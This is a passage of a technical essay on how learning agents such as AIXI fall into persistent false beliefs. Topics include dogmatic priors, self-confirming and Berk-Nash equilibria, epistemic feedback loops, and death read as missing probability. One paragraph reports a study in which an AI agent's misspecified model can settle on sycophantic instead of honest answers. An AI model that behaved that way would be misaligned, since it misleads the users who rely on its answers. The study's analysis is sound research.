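The proof uses an environment with two actions, which we can call Stay and Try. Stay always gives a reward of one half. Try leads into a long corridor where the agent receives no reward. The corridor gets longer over time, so if the agent enters it in cycle $t$, discounting makes everything beyond it worth at most $1/t$. Suppose AIXI keeps entering the corridor forever.

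1. Each time it enters, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, which shrinks towards zero.
2. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's own estimate of that value must shrink towards zero as well.
3. But AIXI could always choose Stay instead. The environment is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has never fallen below its prior weight $w$. Staying for ever therefore has an estimated value of at least $w/2$.
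4. Since $w/2$ is a fixed positive number, the estimate for trying eventually falls below it. From then on AIXI, which always picks the action with the highest estimate, can't choose Try. This contradicts the assumption.

So there is a last time that AIXI enters the corridor. A second environment is identical until AIXI has come out for the last time, after which Try gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. This environment is also computable, because a program needs only the number of the cycle at which to switch. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way and receives one half in every cycle from then on, when it could receive 1.

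Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that more exploration isn't worth the expected loss. AIXI stops exploring because it correctly learns how valuable its explorations have been, so the proof depends on the on-policy theorem.

The failure doesn't depend on an unlucky prior, because the argument works for any positive weights. But the second environment is designed to improve only after the agent has stopped checking, and an agent that gives such environments little weight is right, by its own estimate, not to keep checking for them. This is a fair objection to asymptotic optimality as a standard of good behaviour. Agents with added exploration do meet the standard, but they give up some expected reward to do so.

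### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent may explore for a long time before it stops. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct universal priors under which AIXI may never explore. They call these priors dogmatic because the agent acts as if it must obey an ideology or go to hell.

Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, such as "wait by the river", let $\xi$ be any universal mixture, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number. The feared environment $\nu$ works as follows.

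- As long as the agent has always done what $\pi$ prescribes, $\nu$ gives every percept the same probability as $\xi$ does.
- From the agent's first departure from $\pi$, $\nu$ returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 in every cycle for ever.

The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because it contains $\xi$ with positive weight, and $\xi$ contains every computable environment with positive weight. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows.

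Suppose the robot has followed $\pi$ so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of the feared environment is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

because $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ are equal and cancel. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the weight is about 0.91, and it is the same after one cycle as after a billion. Meadow and Salt kept their odds for the same reason. But Salt was a single hypothesis, whereas $\nu$ reproduces the predictions of the whole mixture, including everything the mixture learns along the way. So the robot can become an excellent forecaster of life by the river without becoming any less afraid of leaving.

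It remains to check that the fear decides what the robot does. If it obeys $\pi$, both parts of the prior predict the same rewards, so obeying has a value of at least $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. If it disobeys, $\nu$ predicts nothing but zeros, while $\xi$ can promise at most 1. Disobeying is therefore worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \times 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

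So whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, disobeying $\pi$ is worth at most 0.091. If waiting by the river yields a reward of 0.2 per cycle, the robot waits, even if, under $\xi$, the far side of the ridge is practically certain to yield 1 forever.

The robot's belief in the feared environment would survive a billion cycles of obedience. The robot leaves the river only if its prospects there become so poor that it has almost nothing to lose. If it then sees anything but a blank image, or receives any reward, it immediately and permanently assigns the feared environment zero weight.

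In the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one contributor describes an AIXI that only ever outputs "I am stupid", because its prior predicts zero reward forever after any other output. Withholding all reward until the agent tries something else might cure it. But the contributor notes that this may be impossible in practice if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because a stray reward from a hardware fault could be enough to keep the agent repeating the phrase.

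The construction above requires the mixture to be on the agent's list of environments. Leike's thesis removes this requirement by giving each environment a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from $\pi$ and then punishes it. The prior moves most of each environment's weight to its twin. While the agent follows $\pi$, its observations can't distinguish an environment from its twin, so the twins together keep a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, or 0.9 in our example. Dogmatism therefore doesn't depend on a special property of universal mixtures.

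Dogmatic agents can do badly even at very easy tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third digit right. The average reward of $\pi$ is one third, which is above $\varepsilon$, so AIXI with the corresponding prior sticks to $\pi$ and does worse than it would by tossing a coin. The exception is an agent that cares only about the current cycle, which predicts well because the punishment it expects for leaving $\pi$ would affect only later rewards.

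Patience helped in the two-action example, but it doesn't help in the feared environment. In the two-action example, the agent loses one cycle's reward on a bad trial, so the threshold for trying B approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. In the feared environment, the agent loses all future reward after its first wrong step, and a more patient agent has more future reward to lose. Leike and Hutter identify a class of environments in which a Bayesian agent becomes optimal as it looks further ahead. In these environments, the agent can always get from any state to any other. Its prior must also be limited to environments of this kind, so it must rule out permanent punishment before it starts.

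### Why a few bits can cost an agent everything

Changing the universal machine increases a predictor's total loss by at most a constant number of bits. Leike and Hutter show that no similar theorem is possible for AIXI.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the ordinary mixture $\xi$ has one eleventh of the total weight in the dogmatic prior. By dominance, a predictor that uses the dogmatic prior loses at most $\log_2 11$ bits (about 3.5) more in total than one that uses $\xi$. It loses nothing extra on the percepts of an obedient agent, since $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about them. But a robot that chooses its actions with the same prior may forgo most of the available reward in every cycle.

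A wrong prior can persist longer in an agent than in a predictor because an agent's prior affects which data it receives. A predictor's data do not depend on its predictions, so a bad hypothesis keeps making bad forecasts and losing weight. But if an agent's hypothesis is wrong only about actions the agent has not tried, it makes no bad forecasts and loses no weight, so the agent can go on acting on it indefinitely.

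An agent also either takes an action or doesn't, so a tiny change in weight can produce a large and permanent change in reward if it moves the agent across a threshold. Suppose one agent in the two-action example starts with a $p$ of 0.12 and another with 0.14, both with a discount factor of 0.9. Their priors differ by about a quarter of a bit, and their forecasts for A are identical. But if B is good, the first agent receives 0.6 in every cycle, while the second tries B and receives 1 in every cycle from then on.

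The constants can also be a problem for predictors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to approximate one machine's universal mixture and then tested on environments drawn from another machine's prior. The guarantee has the same form for every environment and test length, but the bound on the extra error includes the training error multiplied by $4^c$, where the two machines' program lengths differ by at most $c$ bits. If $c$ is only 10, that factor is about a million. It is still fixed for a given pair of machines, and AIXI has no comparable guarantee for reward.

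Leike and Hutter express their result using the Legg-Hutter intelligence score, the weighted average over environments that AIXI maximizes when its own prior supplies the weights. For any machine used to set the scoring weights, there is another machine whose AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any AIXI, one can choose the weights so that it scores almost 0 while some other policy scores almost 1. Under suitable weights, even a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

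The paper constructs another bad prior, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. On the machine that produces it, every program begins with $m$ arbitrary digits, which scramble the agent's first $m$ actions before the rest of the program receives them. All scramblings have equal weight, so on average every action leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities, and AIXI is indifferent between all policies for its entire life. This prior requires far more distortion than the dogmatic one. The original machine's programs need $m$ extra bits to run on the scrambling machine, but at most 4 to run on the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

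### Whether the objection depends on contrived priors

The obvious defence is that an agent that believes disobedience leads to endless misery is right to obey, and that it holds this belief only because somebody built it in. A participant in the online discussion was asked how else one should act if one might be in either heaven or hell. The participant answered, "Follow your priors", and added that the prior for hell had been made unnaturally high. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe AIXI's prior as mathematically motivated from first principles, not arbitrary.

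The agent is optimal by its own beliefs, but this is a weak guarantee, because for any computable policy that keeps earning a reasonable reward, there is a universal prior that makes it optimal. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it, even one that only ever waits by the river. For any policy and any rival that would at some point act differently, there is an environment that gives the policy a reward of 1 forever from that point and gives the rival 0.

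Fear of untried actions can be useful. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses it deliberately. An agent with an open-minded prior can never rule out that some event that hasn't happened yet will bring the lowest possible reward from then on, and the paper treats the resulting caution as key to safety. A designer who worries about what an agent might do may want it to avoid untried actions. This supports choosing a prior for its effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent's resulting beliefs about those actions are accurate.

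The complaint that dogmatic priors are contrived is stronger. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them "should be considered unnatural", and participants in the online discussion suspected that an ordinary programming language would avoid the problem, although they admitted that nobody had proved it. An engineer probably wouldn't produce this exact prior by accident, but a prior can stop an agent from exploring without predicting hell. In the two-action example, giving B a probability of 0.12 was enough, and that number doesn't seem contrived.

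First principles also do not determine which machine should run the programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the prior based on program length a natural choice but warns that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour. Researchers would have to define the "natural" machine that Rathmanner and Hutter asked for to exclude the bad priors, and they have not yet agreed on a criterion.

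Hutter suggested requiring that a short program be able to translate the chosen machine's programs for some reference machine. One could also require a short translation in the other direction, so that no environment with a short program on one machine needs a very long one on the other. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. By their figures, translating from the reference machine to the dogmatic one takes at most 4 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the length of the reverse translation depends mainly on how complicated the reference machine and the policy are. "Always wait" is a very simple policy, so a limit on translation length loose enough to admit most reasonable machines could easily admit a machine with that dogma.

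In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine by letting machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and seeing which machines came up most often in the long run. He found that the process never settles into stable proportions. Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that a weighted mixture of all universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture can be written this way. So instead of choosing a machine, one has to choose how much weight to give each machine.

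Most theorems about program length hold only up to a constant, as *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes, so specialists have had little need to agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone adopt one machine as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. A sensible convention would keep the constants in theorems about prediction small and stop anyone from designing a machine to suit a favourite policy. But the agreed machine would still assign a particular probability to a reward beyond the ridge. If that probability fell just below the robot's threshold for going to look, the robot would stay by the river, and its history would be the same whether or not the reward was there.

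## Self-confirming beliefs and the loops that sustain them

Suppose the robot believes that hikers throw stones at robots. Whenever a hiker comes down to the river, the robot sounds a siren to cut the encounter short, and the noise is so unpleasant that the hiker throws a stone. The robot's prediction is therefore right every time. The robot also believes that these hikers would have thrown stones even if it had stayed silent. That belief is false, but the robot never discovers this because it always sounds the siren.

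The forecast of a stone is a self-fulfilling belief: it becomes true because the agent acts on it. The belief about silent robots is self-confirming. It agrees with everything the robot sees while acting on it, but it is false about something the robot never sees. A longer record would not expose either belief, because all the robot's forecasts are already correct. Some other false beliefs last even though they lead to visibly poor forecasts, and some last because the agent has unknowingly produced evidence for them.

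### Equilibria in which nobody is surprised

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of a game, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually follow. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker condition. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play, meaning in situations that arise. Beliefs about other situations may be wrong, and however often the players repeat the equilibrium, none of them observes anything that contradicts their beliefs.

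An employee might never ask for a rise because she thinks her employer would dismiss her, when he would really say yes. Every year she expects the same salary and gets it. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because her best reply to the employer's real strategy is to ask.

Kalai and Lehrer, in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, define a closely related idea called subjective equilibrium. Each player again replies best to their own beliefs, and those beliefs assign each possible course of play the same probability that the real strategies give it, so statistical updating can only reinforce the beliefs. They also show that if every player sees every action, behaviour in a subjective equilibrium approximates behaviour in some Nash equilibrium. The employee's case suggests why. An employer who really would dismiss her for asking would produce the same history. He would lose nothing by this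 policy, because she never asks, and her silence would be a best reply to it. Someone who had only the history could not tell whether her fear was justified.

The robot by the river is in a worse position than the employee. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the match with Nash equilibrium breaks down when agents have to learn their rewards from experience and see only part of what happens. The employee is wrong about another player, and her belief would be true if that player acted differently. But if the robot is wrong about the ground beyond the ridge, no change in the other players' strategies would make its belief true. The link to Nash equilibrium can fail even in ordinary games. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that under a condition they called consistency, together with other conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium.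 *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved this with a counterexample.

In *Subjective games and equilibria*, Kalai and Lehrer (1995) extend the idea to a single player choosing among options with unknown payoffs. In the two-action example, the agent that never tried action B was in a subjective equilibrium from its first cycle.

Occasional experiments remove some of these beliefs more easily than others. The code of Hammurabi let accused people clear themselves by surviving in the river, which relied on the superstition that the guilty were more likely to drown. If a lawgiver had instead announced that lightning would strike the guilty dead, anyone who stole once and lived would have had evidence against this claim. To learn how often innocent people drown, somebody would have to see a crime followed by a false accusation, and both may be rare where people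 fear the river.

### Tested actions and known odds

The agent in the two-action example maximised expected reward and still stopped exploring. Many people also dislike unknown odds, beyond any dislike of risk. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017) shows that it favours actions the agent has already tested.

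One of their examples uses an urn of black, green and yellow balls. The player knows that a third of the balls are black but not how the rest divide between green and yellow. In each round she bets one euro on a colour and afterwards learns only whether she has won. If she always bets on black, she wins about a third of the time, as she expected. When she loses, she learns that the ball was green or yellow, but not which, so even after a thousand rounds she knows no more about the shares of those two colours than she did at the start. If she bet on yellow instead, she could estimate the share of yellow balls from her winning rate and work out the share of green ones by subtraction.

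Battigalli and colleagues use the following formula for the value of an action $a$:

$$V(a) = \phi^{-1}\Big( \sum_{p} \mu(p)\, \phi\big(R(a,p)\big) \Big)$$

Here $p$ is a possible composition of the urn, $\mu(p)$ is the player's credence in it, and $R(a,p)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ if $p$ is the true composition. The function $\phi$ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If $\phi$ is linear, the formula gives the ordinary average. If its graph bends downwards, the value falls when the possible rewards are far apart.

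Suppose she thinks it equally likely that none of the balls are yellow and that two thirds are. By the ordinary average, a bet on yellow is worth one third of a euro, the same as a bet on black. If $\phi$ is the square root, the bet on black is still worth one third, because its odds are the same under both compositions, but the bet on yellow is worth $(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2/3})^2$, which is one sixth. She may still bet on yellow if she cares enough about later rounds, since she could then bet on the better colour. But by her own valuation she gives up one sixth of a euro on that first bet, whereas an ambiguity-neutral player would give up nothing.

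In Battigalli and colleagues' general result, the player's actions and beliefs settle with probability 1. Her final action is the best one for a single round given her final beliefs. Those beliefs rule out every model that disagrees with what the action reveals, but they may be wrong about anything else. Battigalli and colleagues call well-tested actions "certainty traps". Greater aversion to ambiguity makes the trap harder to leave, because it lowers the value of actions with uncertain odds but not of the tested action. It also makes long-run behaviour harder to predict, because there are more actions on which the player could settle.

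### The hot stove effect

Agents can also become biased against an option by avoiding what has gone badly, even if they have no dislike of ambiguity. Jerker Denrell and James March described this in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true mean is 0. A thousand agents each try it once and estimate its mean by averaging their own payoffs. About 500 win and estimate +1, while the rest lose and estimate −1. At this point the errors cancel, and the average estimate is about 0.

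The agents that lost on their first try now abandon the option and keep their estimate of −1 for good. The others continue, and as they collect more payoffs their estimates fall from +1 towards the true mean of 0. The average across all thousand agents therefore falls towards

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = -0.5$$

and stays there. Every payoff was a fair draw, and the average was correct after one draw each. It became wrong because the agents that overestimated the option went on to correct their mistake and the agents that underestimated it did not.

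An option that always pays 0 has the same mean as the variable option but never produces a loss, so the agents' average estimate of it stays at 0. An observer who saw most of these agents avoid the variable option might conclude that they disliked risk, when they had only stopped choosing it after a loss.

The figure of −0.5 depends on agents treating one payoff as a reliable estimate. A Bayesian agent that knew how noisy the payoffs were would lower its estimate much less after one loss. If its prior matched the real mix of good and bad options, its estimates would be correct on average across that mix, whatever its stopping rule. But some of the options it abandoned would still be better than it thought, and it would get no more data about them.

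### Predictions that make themselves true

A self-fulfilling belief differs from all these cases because it is true. Suppose a widely read analyst publishes the probability that a certain type of bank will fail within the year. If she publishes 2 per cent, depositors stay calm and 2 per cent of the banks fail. If she publishes 90 per cent, depositors rush to withdraw their money and 90 per cent fail. Write $f(p)$ for the failure rate that follows a published forecast of $p$. A forecast is self-fulfilling if

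$$p = f(p)$$

and both 2 and 90 per cent satisfy this equation. An analyst who has always published 90 per cent can look back over a thousand banks, find about 900 failures and conclude that her method works. Her record is typical of banks with such a forecast. But it includes no banks for which she published 2 per cent, so it doesn't show her that the failures depended on what she wrote.

Rewarding the analyst for accuracy won't reliably make her choose the better outcome. Under log loss, her average loss is 0.14 bits per bank with the 2 per cent forecast and 0.47 with the 90 per cent forecast, so she does better by keeping depositors calm. But if a panic would destroy 99.9 per cent of the banks, forecasting that would give her a loss of only about 0.01 bits per bank, because each bank's fate would be even closer to certain than under the 2 per cent forecast.

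### The best-fitting wrong model

In the cases discussed so far, the agents' forecasts matched what they saw, at least in the long run. An agent can also settle into a routine with a model that doesn't match what it sees, if the other models it considers fit even worse. Economists call such a set of models misspecified, meaning that the agent gives no weight to the true model or to any model close to it.

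Suppose the robot can drive to the river with or without chains on its wheels. With chains it earns a reward of 0.6 whatever the ground is like. With bare wheels it earns 1 on firm ground and 0 on soft ground. It considers only two hypotheses, that the ground is soft on 30 per cent of mornings or on 70 per cent, and it assumes that its choice of wheels doesn't affect how often the ground is soft. But the chains churn up the track, so the ground is actually soft on 60 per cent of mornings if the robot uses chains and on 20 per cent if it doesn't.

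To find which hypothesis will win, compare the average extra log loss that each one suffers relative to the true probabilities. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y) \log_2 \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

where $p^*$ gives the true probabilities of the outcomes $y$ and $p$ gives the hypothesis's. With chains, the divergence is 0.03 bits a morning for the 70 per cent hypothesis and 0.28 for the other. After a hundred mornings, 60 of them soft, the odds have moved by a factor of about 23 million towards 70 per cent. The robot then thinks bare wheels would earn 0.3, so it keeps the chains. If it had started with bare wheels and kept them on long enough, it would have become equally sure of the 30 per cent hypothesis.

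| Wheels in use | Mornings with soft ground | Hypothesis that wins | Expected reward of bare wheels, by that hypothesis | Reward the robot really earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | 60% | 70% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bare | 20% | 30% | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.8 |

Both routines are Berk-Nash equilibria, a term Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to a belief that fits the data produced by that action at least as well as any other belief the agent can hold. The term is partly named after Berk, who showed in 1966 that an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong comes to believe those with the smallest divergence from the truth.

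Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove which of these routines can last. Their first theorem shows that if an agent eventually repeats one action for ever, that action must be a best reply to every mixture of the hypotheses that tie for best fit, because the agent's credence may wander among them for ever. They call this stronger condition uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. It applies however patient the agent is, since an agent that still saw any value in experimenting would not have settled on one action. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will settle, and they credit Nyarko (1991) with pointing out that actions and beliefs can cycle.

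In the other direction, they prove that an equilibrium can last if its action is strictly better than the alternatives under each of the best-fitting hypotheses. For any probability below 1, there is a range of starting beliefs from which the agent settles on that action with at least that probability. If the agent thinks its actions don't affect the outcomes, as our robot does, each such equilibrium has some chance of becoming permanent from any starting belief that rules out none of the hypotheses on the list. A robot that starts with equal credence in its two hypotheses begins with chains. There is a 16 per cent chance that the first two mornings are firm, in which case it takes the chains off and may never put them back on.

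Fudenberg and colleagues call the robot's mistake causation neglect. The mistake leaves the robot no reason to experiment, because it observes the ground every morning and believes it would have found the same ground with other wheels.

Unlike the belief about silent robots, this one conflicts with the robot's record. Over a thousand mornings with chains, the robot expects about 700 soft ones and gets about 600, a gap of nearly seven standard deviations. Anyone who compared the forecasts with the record would notice, but the robot can only believe what is on its list, as with the alternating mornings. A longer list could remove the mismatch without correcting the mistake. If the robot could believe in any percentage, it would settle on 60, and its forecasts would match the record. It would then think bare wheels were worth 0.4 and keep the chains.

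*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same theory to an AI agent that chooses between honest and sycophantic answers. If the agent's model is correct, honesty is the only equilibrium whenever honest answers are more likely to be rewarded than sycophantic ones. With the paper's misspecified model, honesty is guaranteed only if the chance of reward is above one half for honest answers and below one half for sycophantic ones. If the chances were 80 per cent for honesty and 60 per cent for sycophancy, a correct model would guarantee honesty, but the misspecified one would not.

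### Attitudes that produce their own evidence

The robot with chains had false hypotheses but no preference about which was true. In *Epistemic Feedback Loops*, Hughes examines people whose wishes, fears or suspicions shape the evidence they receive. Camille, the intimidating head of a media company, wishes its finances were stable. She unknowingly pressures her finance chief to tell her they are, and then believes him. Levi fears that his football teammates dislike him, so he unconsciously looks for signs that they like him and avoids signs that they don't. Finn has an unconscious racist bias and suspects that his neighbour, a young black man, is angry. The suspicion makes the man's neutral face look angry to Finn.

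Hughes defines an epistemic feedback loop as one in which an agent's attitude towards a claim causes the agent to unknowingly manufacture evidence for it, and the agent then believes the claim. Some loops are harmless. In Hughes's example, Josie wants to be more comfortable, so she lies down on the sofa and comes to believe that she is comfortable. This loop is harmless because her wish produced the evidence by making the belief true.

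Hughes thinks Camille, Levi and Finn go wrong in how they acquire their evidence, not in how they respond to it. Camille would have been reasonable to believe the finance chief if he had spoken freely. If she heard his report with no idea that she had influenced it, suspending judgement would even be a failing. But the way she gets reports could easily have given her the same answer even if the company had been close to ruin.

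This separates Camille from people who are merely unlucky. Hughes describes Annie, who walks past 44 rue d'Aboukir in Paris and takes it for an apartment building, although it is a façade hiding a ventilation shaft. Annie's evidence misleads her too, but her method of gathering it, looking at buildings, goes wrong only in abnormal circumstances, while Camille's goes wrong in quite ordinary ones.

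Suppose Camille starts with even odds that her company is stable. She assumes that her finance chief would report stability with probability 0.95 if the company were stable and 0.10 if it were failing. His report therefore multiplies the odds by 9.5 and raises her confidence to about 90 per cent. But under pressure, he would report stability with probability 0.90 even if the company were failing. The correct multiplier is 0.95/0.90, so her confidence should be about 51 per cent.

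A Bayesian could therefore object that Camille's mistake is a misspecified model that omits her own influence on the report. Hughes comes close to this when he notes that if such people knew where their evidence came from, it would no longer be evidence for them. The two diagnoses agree in practice for Camille, but Hughes's account works better for creatures that have no model of their own biases, such as his example of Wolsey, a dog that sees a stick as a sausage because he hopes for one.

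But nobody can easily apply Hughes's test to themselves. It depends on which circumstances are normal for a way of gathering evidence, and Hughes treats normality as a basic notion that we have to judge case by case. Camille would judge her own case by what she knows of her finance chief, and he told her much of that under pressure.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also have untested beliefs about itself. AIXI predicts only its percepts, but the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a rule that generates both the agent's actions and the percepts that follow. The agent updates on both, so its own choice can be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

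The paper illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 more against an unconnected opponent, whatever that opponent does. But against an exact copy, which always makes the same choice, cooperating gives 1 more. An agent of this kind that cares only about the current round should cooperate once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

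Suppose two identical agents each start with a credence of 0.3 that the other is a copy, and 0.7 that it is an opponent with an independently chosen policy. The odds of a copy are 0.43 to 1, so both defect. Each agent then sees that the other acted as it did, which raises the odds. If half of the independent policies would also have defected in the first round, the odds become 0.86 to 1 and the agents defect again. If 40% would have defected in both rounds, the odds then reach 1.07 to 1 and the agents cooperate from then on. If the agents instead start with a credence of 0.1, and a quarter of the independent policies always defect against a defector, the odds never exceed 0.44 to 1 and the agents always defect. In both cases, the agents' forecasts of each other come true.

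An agent that doesn't treat itself as part of the world can also reach this cooperation if it believes that its environment copies its action, so that cooperating *causes* the opponent to cooperate. The belief is false in this game, because the opponent is a separate agent that chooses at the same moment. But the history is the same as it would be if the belief were true, so this belief about cause and effect is self-confirming.

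The paper proves that such agents approach what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its beliefs about the universe, including itself, and those beliefs are arbitrarily accurate about what actually happens. If the agents see different things, their private histories may be correlated, and they approach a version of the equilibrium that allows for this. The proof requires each agent to give the true universe positive prior weight, which is difficult when that universe contains the agent. The paper meets this requirement by assuming an oracle, a device no one can build, that answers questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle.

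These results are for agents that plan without limit. An agent that needs less computation plans a fixed number of steps and assumes that it will then act as it predicts. Even a one-step planner can gain the equivalent of longer planning. As it learns to predict its own one-step planning, adding one more step gives it the equivalent of two steps, then three, and so on. The 2023 paper that introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, proved that this works under the assumption that the agent's predictions about itself are not much worse after an arbitrary action than after the actions it normally takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls its version of this assumption the "sensibly off-policy" condition.

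Suppose staying by the river gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle. Crossing a bridge takes one cycle and gives no reward, but afterwards the left-hand path gives 1 per cycle forever and the right-hand path gives 0. The robot knows all this but predicts that it would turn right if it crossed. If it plans only one step ahead, it values crossing at 0 and stays. It would actually turn left, but it never crosses, so it never learns this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's expected future reward by the river is 0.4 below the best possible, and after crossing it would be 1 below. The condition requires the second shortfall to be less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the first. Here it is 2.5 times the first, so the condition rules out the kind of mistaken prediction that keeps the robot by the river.

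*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI's assumption as technical and slightly unnatural, and notes that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* then proved that the assumption can fail for agents with a Solomonoff prior. It builds on the dogmatic prior to construct a universal machine and a computable environment in which an agent with a fixed planning depth never comes to act optimally, even by its own beliefs. Agents that plan further ahead as time passes don't need the assumption, because they eventually plan far enough ahead to avoid this failure.

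Even for those agents, reaching a subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little behavior when they have to learn their rewards. The paper proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies such an equilibrium. For example, a robot can be in one whether it always sounds its siren at hikers or never does.

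## Observations filtered by survival, location or altered sensors

In the cases so far, an agent missed a mistake because of its choices or its list of hypotheses. But some data never reach an agent, whatever it does or believes. An agent can consult its history only while it survives, it observes only from its own location, and its sensors may alter what it records.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

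AIXI's mixture includes Levin's semi-measures, the hypotheses whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. If one of them gives 0.6 to a cloudy image and 0.3 to a clear one, 0.1 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h_t$ and an action $a_t$, it is

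$$L_\nu(h_t, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

If no percept arrives, the agent's policy has nothing to work on, and the agent never acts again.

For an agent that maximises reward, Martin and colleagues prove that dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The agent's choices can therefore depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example. In each cycle the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous action with a reward of 2, which has a one-half chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle $t$ has the weight $2^{-t}$, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe policy worth −2 and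 the perilous one −1/3. The agent then prefers the perilous policy, because death's reward of 0 is higher than any reward it could get by living. The same subtraction wouldn't change the preferences of an agent that was certain to go on receiving percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter think it equally natural to read missing probability as ignorance. The mixture includes hypotheses with missing probability because no algorithm can identify and remove the programs that stall, not because anyone was trying to model danger. On this reading, the agent in the first example doesn't know how to divide the missing 0.1, so its probability for a cloudy image is between 0.6 and 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a chance of death. They also prove that the Choquet integral, a standard way of valuing actions when some probability is unassigned, agrees with the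 usual formula for AIXI's expected reward, so nobody could tell from AIXI's behaviour which reading was correct.

They seem right about the mixture as a whole. But any sequence of death risks corresponds to some semi-measure, so interpreting the missing probability as the chance of death is still a good way to study an agent in a dangerous environment.

### Why surviving agents conclude that they are safe

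Under the Risky hypothesis, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed at each step. The Safe hypothesis is the same except that nothing can destroy the robot. Dividing each percept's probability under Risky by the total for all percepts, which is called normalisation, gives its probability under Safe. For example, a percept with probability 0.495 under Risky has probability 0.5 under Safe.

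Whatever the robot observes, each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of Safe by 1/0.99. After 500 steps the factor is

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.99}\right)^{500} \approx 152$$

A robot that started with even odds is now 99.3 per cent sure of Safe and estimates about a 0.007 per cent risk of being destroyed at the next step. Only its own destruction would have favoured Risky, and it can't learn from that. Starting with odds against Safe only delays this result. If the program for Safe is 10 bits longer, the odds of Safe start at 1 to 1,024 and become even after about 690 steps.

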